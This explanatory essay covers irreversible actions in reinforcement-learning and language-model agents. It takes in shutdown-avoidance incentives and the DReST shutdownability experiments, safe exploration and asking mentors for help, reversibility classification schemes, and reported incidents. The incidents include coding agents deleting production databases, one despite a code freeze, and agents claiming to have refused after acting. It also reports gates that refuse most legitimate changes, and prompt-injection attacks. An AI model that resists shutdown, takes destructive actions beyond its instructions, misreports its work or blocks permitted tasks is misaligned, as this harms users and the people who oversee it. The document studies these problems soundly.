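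Turner's claim about the next move therefore holds in this example, but it gives little assurance that the vase will stay intact. If the reward depends only on the state tomorrow night, leaving the vase alone today is never worse than breaking it, yet half of these reward functions still lead to a broken vase. If the agent can break the vase only today, breaking it is best for half of the reward functions and leaving it for the other half. Designers often reward a robot only for crossing the room quickly, and such a robot still breaks a vase on its shortest path.

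### Why keeping options open can be dangerous

The preference that saves the bridge also leads the paperclip agent to acquire a second machine. An agent that may need anything later has a reason to collect money, tools and influence now, and to stop other people from using them up. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't do anything after that. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures that optimal policies with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. It adds that no one has yet formalized when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents.

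Harris found some evidence in simulations that two agents with unrelated goals tend to compete for the same useful positions. One far-sighted agent valued being able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor, but it would have had to stand at the entrance to do so, and it valued its own freedom of movement more.

An agent with a known goal should eventually spend what it has gathered. Harris hypothesizes that its POWER will rise at first and then fall, perhaps to zero once it commits everything to that goal, and proposed testing this by tracking an agent's POWER along its path. A resource-gathering agent doesn't start spending until it learns its goal, so a designer who postpones the goal also prolongs the accumulation. Armstrong suggested using the pure resource gatherer as an example of how not to behave, or as a yardstick for measuring accumulation in other agents.

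An agent that values its options could still give them up when asked. Thorstad argues that an agent's goals may include respect for what people want, and that a request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Whether the agent complies depends on what it has learned to value, which the theorems don't determine.

### Choosing at random on purpose

Thornley and colleagues aim to remove an agent's motive for avoiding shutdown while leaving its other preferences in place. They propose that the agent have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent should do its task as well as possible in whatever time it has, and choose at random between having more time and having less.

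They train this with a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent repeats the same task many times in a row, and in the i-th attempt its reward is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m).

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose. N is how often it has already chosen that length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The formula divides by m so that the best short trajectory and the best long one are equally good.

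The factor with λ then penalises repetition. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long trajectory in its first attempt. In the second, the factor is 0.95 for choosing long again and 1.05 for choosing short. The agent can't tell the attempts apart, so it can't alternate, and the best it can do is choose each length with probability one half. Always taking the first option on the list is also optimal in an ordinary tie, but not under DReST. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy randomises evenly between lengths and collects as much as possible for each length.

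The experiments measure the first property as neutrality, the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness is the fraction of the achievable score that the agent gets, given its chosen length. In the first gridworld, agents trained with DReST reached a neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90, while agents trained with an ordinary reward reached 0.20 and 0.94.

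*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to neural networks and language models. In gridworlds they hadn't seen in training, DReST agents scored about 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness, while ordinary agents scored 0.64 to 0.67 on usefulness. The language models answered prompts about when to be shut down. In one prompt, the model could be shut down after 50,000 steps and deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps and deliver one scoring 9 or 7. It was meant to choose the 5 and the 9 equally often and avoid the other two.

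The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these neutrality scores:

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Each score comes from eight answers per prompt, and with so few answers a fair coin would average only about 0.90. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported a neutrality of almost exactly 1 for two smaller models, but some of its results depended partly on the order in which the prompt listed the options. The update randomised the order and let the models reason before answering.

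An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be no use in practice. The hope is that when shutdown times are uncertain, an agent with no preference between earlier and later shutdown won't accept a lower score to change the odds. The update tested this with prompts in which a model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score whenever shutdown came. DReST models did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with an ordinary reward, and 17 to 27 points less often when the expected gain was small. This is a clear shift in the intended direction, though DReST models still sometimes made this trade.

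Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much. If a short trajectory yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, a neutral agent averages 50.5 coins instead of 100, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score because the score only compares trajectories of the same length. The gap can grow without limit. Thornley and colleagues accept this loss because an agent that reliably chose the longer trajectory might also resist shutdown.

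This randomness can do harm in the original corridor. Suppose the agent can choose to be shut down after two steps or after seven. With seven steps, it takes B and then A, so DReST preserves the correct order. With two steps, it can reach only A, and taking A collapses the bridge. An agent that chooses the two lengths equally often therefore puts B out of reach half the time, both for itself and for anyone who comes later.

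If the shutdown time is uncertain and the agent can't affect it, the agent has no length to choose, but it must still choose an order. Taking A first is better if shutdown comes after two steps, and taking B first is better if it comes after seven. The condition that the agent shouldn't give anything up to change the odds doesn't determine which order to choose, because each is better for one of the two lengths.

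## Irreversible actions the agent cannot recognise in advance

Someone rebuilt the bridge before every attempt, so the learner in the corridor could find out that picking up A brings the bridge down and use that in later attempts. Without rebuilding, it would find out only when it was too late to get B. Looking further ahead doesn't help an agent that doesn't know what its actions do. A side-effect penalty doesn't help either, because the agent can't estimate what an action would put out of reach.

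### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose an agent stands between two doors that lock behind it. In one world, going left gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and going right gives no reward ever. In the other world, the two are swapped. The agent cannot tell beforehand which world it is in. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

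Over T steps, the best policy takes the correct door immediately and earns T, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of that. Let p be the probability that the agent goes left. This probability is the same in both worlds, because the agent has observed nothing that differs between them. Its expected regret is therefore:

If left pays: (1 − p)T

If right pays: pT

The expected regrets in the two worlds add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of T/2 in both worlds, and one that always goes left has none in one world and T in the other. A better algorithm can only change p, so every learner has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one world. Waiting outside doesn't help, since the agent earns nothing there and learns nothing about the doors.

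The room without rewards is a trap, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* defines as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time. An irreversible choice doesn't always lead to a trap, since the door to the good room locks too. An agent can also lose a goal without entering a trap. In the corridor, an agent that doesn't discount and takes A first loses a single reward of 1, so its regret stays at 1 however long it continues. If B were a well that gave a reward at every step, an agent that lost access to it would be in a trap.

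An agent could also act on its best guess. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that left is the rewarded choice, it goes left. This approach, called Bayes-optimality, maximises expected reward given the agent's initial beliefs. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a post on machine learning theory, points out that it guarantees nothing in any specific environment and takes too much computation in general. A guarantee requires some further assumption about the world, what the agent already knows, or who can help it.

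### Assuming that the agent can recover

The most common assumption is that there are no traps. If the doors didn't lock, the agent could try one room, leave if it found no reward, and lose only a few steps. Many learning algorithms with proven guarantees depend on this assumption because they essentially try everything. But the post on imperceptible rewards notes that an agent's own destruction is usually a trap.

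Some theorists instead measure the agent against the best policy from its current state, regardless of how it got there. An agent locked in the room without rewards then has no further regret, because every action there is equally good. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* objects that this measure counts such an agent as successful.

Another option is to reset the world after each attempt, so that the agent can try both doors and take the correct one from the third attempt on. This works in games and in accurate simulators. But if a simulation of an expensive spacecraft or of surgery leaves out something that matters, the agent may make its first serious mistake in the real world.

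### Exploring only where there is a way back

A careful skier doesn't go down into a valley without a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a rule for exploration. Their agent starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the worlds it might be in. Someone recalls it at a random time T, and it then has to return to its starting state. A policy is δ-safe if

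E[P(return to start from S_T under πᵣ)] ≥ δ.

Here S_T is the agent's state when it is recalled, and πᵣ is the policy it uses to get back. The average is over the possible worlds and everything that may happen before the recall. The agent explores as much as it can using only δ-safe policies.

The agent has to use the same return policy in every world it considers possible. Leaving can therefore be unsafe even when the agent is certain there is a way back, for example if that way is equally likely to be up or to the left.

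Deciding whether there is a δ-safe policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It replaces the possible worlds with a single average one and subtracts an amount for each move whose outcome is uncertain. Every policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but the condition also rules out some δ-safe policies.

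A test of the method used a simulated rover and real height maps of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps, measured as a reduction in entropy.

| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in entropy |
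|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without the requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much as it did. Using the average world without subtracting anything for uncertainty was no better than having no requirement.

A move can also be dangerous in itself, so the agent has to check for that as well as for a way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested both checks with a rover on a smaller area of Martian terrain. A rover that ignored the way back quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. With both checks, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

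These rovers can estimate how steep a slope is before they drive onto it, but the agent between the two doors has no comparable information about either door. It cannot go back through either one, so a safe explorer would stay outside.

### Learning what can be undone from the order of events

If an agent often sees a vase intact and later broken, but never the other way round, breaking it is probably irreversible. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses this pattern to learn which actions an agent can undo, without labelled examples. The method takes pairs of observations from the agent's past attempts, shuffles each pair, and trains a neural network to predict which came first. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the method treats the step from one to the other as irreversible.

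For an action a in state s, let φ be the probability that the agent returns to s under its current policy. Let φ̄ be the probability that s comes after the state that a leads to, when both appear in the same attempt. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

φ̄ ≥ φ/2.

So if φ̄ is close to zero, the agent hardly ever gets back, but this may be only because it hasn't tried. An agent that always visits the kitchen before the living room gives the network no evidence that it could go back to the kitchen. The method therefore needs an agent whose behaviour changes and includes some randomness.

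If the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ, and can undo an action within K steps, then φ̄ is at least ρᴷ/2. This guarantee is weak when K is large. One push in the Sokoban experiments takes at least 17 moves to undo. If each of the four actions has a probability of at least 2.5%, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, which no practical estimate could distinguish from zero. The network's predictions in Sokoban were still highly accurate, much better than this worst case.

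Based on these predictions, the agent can either receive a penalty for actions that seem hard to reverse or reject them and choose again. With the penalty, an agent learned to solve all 1,000 Sokoban levels in the test set. In Turf, a game where the agent has to reach a goal and ruins any grass it walks on, an agent using rejection learned more slowly but never stepped on the grass during training.

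That perfect record depends on data collected before training, when an agent moving at random often walked on grass. The method therefore requires an agent to make the irreversible mistakes first, somewhere they don't matter. It also wouldn't help with the two doors, because both lock and the order of events is as one-sided for the good room as for the bad one.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticises the method for comparing only observations that are close together in time, which can make it miss actions that take a long time to undo, and for using the same threshold for every state and action. *Learning to Undo* instead estimates directly whether the agent can return within K steps, and adds a rollback operation. Rollback is useful only if something can restore the earlier state, which is impossible in the two-doors example.

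### Training a robot with few resets

A robot arm that pushes an object off the table can't keep practising until someone puts the object back. A person usually has to watch for this throughout training. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to detect such situations themselves and request a reset.

The PAINT method learns a classifier that predicts whether the robot can still get back to where it started. When a person resets the robot, they also label some of the states it has been through since the last reset. They only need to label a few, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. The person can label the middle state of the recording, then the middle state of the half that contains the change from reversible to irreversible, and so on. For a recording of 10,000 steps, this takes about 14 labels.

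Once the robot enters a state it can't recover from, the method replaces the task reward with a constant r, lower than any reward in the task. Entering such a state is then worth r/(1 − γ), less than anything the robot could get by staying where it can recover. In difficult object-handling tasks, the robot needed about 100 resets in 3 million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods.

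Some states are technically reversible but still halt learning, such as when an apple has rolled behind other objects and the agent's arm can barely reach it. Zhang and Weihs (2023), in *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset*, argue that human labels often miss these cases, and use measures that need no labels to decide when to reset. In a task of finding objects in simulated homes, their method succeeded more often than training with regular resets and used 99.97% fewer resets.

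In both methods, the agent asks for help after it gets stuck. A person can pick up an object from the floor but may not be able to repair a collapsed bridge. When a person can't undo the damage, the agent has to ask before it acts.

### Asking someone who knows

In the two-door example, the agent needs to ask only one question. If someone who knows the rooms goes left, the agent learns which world it is in and has no regret. The two-world argument no longer applies, because the agent now has information that differs between the worlds. In larger problems, the difficulty is knowing when to ask.

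In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can hand over any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and what the advisor would do. The agent acts by itself only if the advisor might choose the same action under every hypothesis the agent still takes seriously. The advisor has to avoid traps and have at least a small chance of choosing the best action, but may otherwise perform badly. The agent can therefore outperform its advisor.

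Let H be 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. The bound on regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of questions as H^(1/4). For γ = 0.9999, H is 10,000, and these powers are 1,000 and 10. The actual bounds multiply these figures by factors that increase with the number of hypotheses, so the figures show only how quickly the need for help grows.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Their approach doesn't require a finite list of hypotheses. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these probabilities. A 99.9% chance in each round leaves only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. The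 paper defines regret as the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

The agent assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Using the mentor's advice for situation x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that asking the mentor only occasionally is not enough in general to avoid catastrophe. They divide possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. An agent that asks in only a small share of rounds has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, and over a long enough run catastrophe becomes nearly certain, even if the mentor would never cause one.

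The result is better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where no mistake is fatal. The agent then predicts what the mentor would do. It follows its prediction if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. As the planned number of rounds increases, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero.

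*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent behind the wrong door gets no credit for making the best of it. Over T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps with a question is then:

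| Dimensions | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

According to the paper, the improvement is slow when there are many dimensions, but starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody has for realistic problems. If a sound bridge and a rotten one look alike to the agent, it may apply the mentor's advice about one to the other instead of asking.

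The guarantee is also limited by the mentor's competence. If the mentor doesn't know that picking up A brings down the bridge, both the mentor and the agent may lose B, and the agent still has no regret by this measure.

### What caution costs

An agent that never risks an irreversible action may never reach a goal that requires one. On Mars, the rover couldn't explore at all when it had to be certain of getting back. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's smaller grids, going east gave access to much more unexplored ground but had only an 80% chance of leaving a way back, so an agent that required certainty didn't go. Their approximation also overestimates the risk there by a factor of two, so an agent may stay put even when the actual risk is within its limit.

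Grinsztajn and colleagues found a similar trade-off in choosing the threshold for rejecting actions. If the threshold is too low, the agent overlooks some irreversible actions, and if it is too high, the agent may not learn the task.

PAINT avoids this conflict by assuming that the best policy stays in states from which the robot can return to the start. The corridor violates this assumption, because the agent can't put a resource back after taking it. With γ = 0.9, picking up B is worth 1.66, counting the later trip to A. If PAINT replaced all rewards from then on with −0.1, picking up B would be worth −1, and the agent would leave both resources where they are.

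Sometimes the task requires an irreversible action. The post on imperceptible rewards gives the example of a robot bodyguard that can save someone only by stepping in front of the bullets. A rule that the robot must always be able to return would prevent it from doing its job.

Refusing to choose can also be worse than guessing. In the two-door example, an agent that stays outside has a regret of T in both worlds, twice the expected regret of an agent that tosses a coin. But if the wrong room gives a reward below −1 per step and both worlds are equally likely, staying outside has the higher expected return.

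The agent can avoid making this choice itself by asking a mentor, because the guarantees for agents that ask for help hold even when the agent can't go back. If the mentor takes the left door, the agent can follow, even though the door locks behind it.

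## Language-model agents that delete, send and pay

An agent built on a language model acts through tools, which are programs the model can call. Some of these tools delete records, send messages or make payments, often with no way to undo the result. The model's training text already covers the fact that deletion can be permanent, so the agent doesn't have to learn this by deleting a file. But it may still lack facts about the case at hand, such as whether a backup exists or which database a command will affect.

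Suppose an agent has to move a customer database to a new server. It has to copy the data, check the copy against the original and delete the original. Two percent of copies are faulty, and the check always finds the fault.

| Order | Good copy (98%) | Faulty copy (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, check, delete | task complete | the agent copies again and completes the task |
| Copy, delete, check | task complete | the agent has nothing left to copy from |

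The agent can't compare the copy with the original once the original is gone, so this is a forced ordering, like the lamp and the deposit. But here, deleting first usually works. If a designer runs the agent 20 times and scores only the final contents of the new server, an agent that deletes first has about a two in three chance of a perfect score across all 20 runs.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, criticise benchmarks for this kind of scoring. In AgentBench's database tasks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that verified it. They also cite work by Kapoor and colleagues on tests of web agents, where an agent that stops and one that leaks a user's credit card details both get zero.

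### A deleted course platform

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the live production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer using the agent, published a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the Terraform set-up of the course platform, although Claude advised keeping them separate. The deletion followed in four steps:

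1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform began to create resources that already existed. He stopped it partway.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and it began to do so with Amazon's own command-line tool.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform.
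4. The agent announced that it would switch to the command "terraform destroy", which deletes what the state file lists. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

The command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, along with the servers' network and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Neither Grigorev nor the agent could have reversed the deletion without Amazon.

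The order of steps 3 and 4 was part of the cause. Before the swap, the state file should have listed only the duplicates, so the same command would probably have done what Grigorev wanted. Even then, it would have been safe only by luck, because nobody checked what the file listed before running the command. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the command reached the originals only because of the later swap.

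Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he hadn't fully tested. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and a program tests one every night by restoring it.

A case from July 2025 is closer to the migration example. The product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly planned to create the new folder before moving the files, but it did not check that the first step had worked before starting the second. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files.

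In two other incidents, order mattered less because nobody had asked for the deletion, and doing it later would also have been wrong. Also in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from a production database despite a "code freeze", an instruction to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that in April 2026 the agent wiped the database with a single call, along with the backups, which were on the same storage volume.

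### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Several schemes from 2026 sort an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes:

- **Idempotent:** the action changes nothing in the world, such as reading a file.
- **Reversible:** another action undoes it exactly, as deleting a file undoes creating it.
- **Compensable:** nothing undoes it exactly, but a further action leads to an acceptable result, such as sending a correction after an email or cancelling a ticket for a fee.
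- **Irreversible:** no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that exists nowhere else.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest how much freedom the agent should have in each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing outside changes | act |
| R1, restorable | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | act, then notify |
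| R2, compensable | a further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a known, limited cost | ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | never act without approval |

R1 applies only if the earlier state is on record, the agent can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A tool counts as R4 if the scheme contains no information about it.

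In Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, a program looks for a way back before every call that would change something. A person first records which tools undo which others, with a confidence w between 0 and 1 for each entry. The program then tries to build a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed call, and scores each step:

| Kind of step | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact inverse | w |
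| Inverse that works only under some condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| Permanent use of something, or an effect outside the system | 0 |

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The program refuses the call if it can't complete a sequence or if the score is below 0.80. With w = 0.95, a compensation with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and fails. The program doesn't test whether the sequence would work.

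For the migration, with an email to customers added at the end, the definitions give the following results:

| Step | Zhai's classes | R0–R4 | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | reversible | R1 | exact inverse, deleting the copy |
| Check the copy | idempotent | R0 | no score needed |
| Delete the original without a checked copy | irreversible | R4 | refused |
| Delete the original with a checked copy | reversible | R1 | conditional inverse, allowed if w is at least 0.80 |
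| Email the customers | compensable | R4 | refused |

The R1 entries hold only if no outsider sees or acts on the change. The schemes classify the email differently because a correction can limit the harm but can't make the customers forget what they read.

The two rows for deletion use the same command on the same database, but checking the copy first makes the deletion reversible, because the agent can then copy the data back. If software classifies each call by the current state and blocks irreversible ones, the agent has to check the copy before deleting, even without a rule about order. If the software classifies calls only by the tool's name, it treats both deletions alike.

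Zhai and colleagues propose a "reversibility ratio" for whole tasks, which is the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The ratio ignores the order of actions, so it is the same whether the agent checks before or after deleting. They conclude that at a ratio of ρ, at least a fraction 1 − ρ of an agent's steps will on average have unavoidable costs if the task changes. This doesn't follow unless the agent uses its tools about equally often. For example, an agent with ten tools for sending messages may spend the whole task reading files.

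Some methods for learning agents estimate from experience what an agent can undo, but these schemes rely on labels prepared in advance. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers, with AI assistance, and rated 115 of the tools R4. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. The review wasn't an independent test of accuracy, and some of the differences came from assumptions about who else might see a change or who could reverse it.

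### Tests of the schemes

Zhai and colleagues tested what happens when a user changes the request while the agent is working. Their method goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for the actions after that point, and continues from there. If nothing conflicts, it keeps all the earlier work.

They used three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. Each change contradicted the first compensable action that the agent had already taken. The agent ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3, and another model judged the results from 1 to 5. The averages over 144 runs per method were:

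| Response to the change | Quality | Earlier steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knew of the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the first conflict produced results about as good as a restart and discarded far less work. Neither method matched an agent that had the new request from the start. The tools came with their classes already marked, so the test doesn't show whether an agent can recognise an irreversible action. The first conflict was a compensable action, so the test also provides little evidence about what an agent can save after a truly irreversible one.

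Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using six language models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. POLAR raised the average task reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline tasks, the reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but fell for gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, the two that did best without POLAR. In the shop tasks, it fell for five of the six models, including a drop from 0.455 to 0.213 for gpt-oss-120B. The calls POLAR refused most often there were for returns and exchanges, which customers may reasonably want.

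Even the airline gains may not come from the search for an inverse. Kang and colleagues removed every kind of entry except exact inverses, of which the airline domain had none, so the gate refused nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's task reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Refusing almost every change therefore improved task reward about as much as searching for an inverse did, but task reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

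### An undo that destroys someone else's work

An action an agent can undo by itself may become harder to undo after other people build on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files and databases. In one test, an agent edited a file and a person then changed a different paragraph. In all four variants of the file, restoring the saved version removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's work.

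A three-way merge, which compares the saved version with both sets of changes, removed only the agent's edit. When both sets changed the same line, the merge left the file as it was for someone to sort out. In a database test, the agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database's exact earlier state but also deleted the other user's row.

Both of these pass the standard test of reversibility, which is whether the agent can get back to the earlier state. The same thing can happen in the migration, even with a perfect copy. If customers place orders on the new server and the agent then restores the database from before the move, those orders disappear. Waghmare and Sufi therefore argue that a recovery should be judged by both whether it removes the mistake and whether it preserves later work. In these tests, a guard that first checked for later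 changes preserved them, but it did so by postponing the undo.

### Getting back after a wrong step

Being able to undo an error helps only if the agent does undo it. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. They stopped a successful run partway and led the agent into an error, and the agent then had to return to the state before the error. To check for hidden changes, such as an altered settings file, they replayed the rest of the successful run and tested whether it still led to the right result.

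Agents rarely went back without being told to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had limited success, and EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model tested, recovered in less than 1% of cases on average. When Bang and colleagues explicitly told the agents to return to a particular state, recovery rates rose by an average of about 18 percentage points. The gains were larger for general models than for those trained specifically to operate computers, possibly because that training consists of runs that only move forward.

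Adding a recovery step to complete tasks had mixed effects on the success rate:

| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. A plausible explanation for the losses is that agents sometimes continued after a failed recovery as if it had worked, for example by scrolling through a font menu that was no longer open. The Gemini agent made the same kind of mistake with the missing folder.

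In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from 12 failed attempts at tasks in a computer terminal. Three versions of GPT-5.6 could retry, verify the current result or hand over to another agent. The researchers tried each action once, picked the best and tested it on new trials. The chosen action succeeded 1.4% of the time for the Luna version, 4.5% for Terra and 8.3% for Sol.

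The model failed to follow the test's protocol in 487 of the 864 trials, so these low rates reflect in large part whether it used the required format. They don't mean that the tasks had become impossible. Xu and colleagues also found that separate trials often gave the same best action only because all three actions had failed and tied at zero. With one trial per action, every such match for Luna came from a tie at zero.

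### Puzzles that the agent can make unsolvable

Recovery tests usually assume that recovery is possible, but in Sokoban, pushing one box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *PACE* (2026), which studies how many moves a model should commit to at once, contrasts Sokoban with sliding puzzles, where the player can undo any mistake. Committing to a wrong series of moves wastes time in a sliding puzzle, but in Sokoban it can lose the game before the model has another chance to decide.

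*SokoBench* (2026) also uses Sokoban to test long-range planning and has the model write its solution as a list of moves. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) includes one-box puzzles with such "trap states". A test of foresight should record separately whether a failed agent ran out of moves or made the puzzle unsolvable, because a success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

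*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives agents 50 tasks described in ordinary language, ten of which have no solution. The agent can gather information freely, but an attempt ends if it tries an action whose preconditions don't hold. This rule penalises acting without checking, but it doesn't catch every fatal choice, because pushing a box into a corner is a valid move even when it puts the goal out of reach.

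Agents also have to recognise when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests this with pairs of tasks, including some where the reason to stop appears only after the agent has begun work. It found cases in which agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A test that checked only the agent's final message would count these as successes.

### How often to check

Checking before every step would prevent many of these failures, but it would also slow the agent down. A check is worth its cost when

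c < p × L,

where c is the time the check takes, p is the probability that it finds a mistake, and L is the time lost if the mistake goes through. Suppose p is 2% and the loss is 24 hours, as long as Grigorev's database was gone. A check before deletion is then worth up to about 29 minutes. If the agent could undo the step in one minute, the check would be worth little more than a second. So an agent can usually work quickly through reversible steps, and check their results before it takes one that it can't undo.

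Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built pauses of this kind into agents. An agent has to stop if it lacks required information, can't confirm that an earlier step worked, or has no approval for a major change. It then asks a question, makes one limited check or hands over to a person. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, the pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios remained usable.

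Requests for approval add up quickly. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted how many times each rule would have required a person's approval. Some runs included attacks, with malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent was reading.

| Rule | Attacks caught, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no request, of 770 |
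|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask about any change | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Use the R0–R4 classes and track what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

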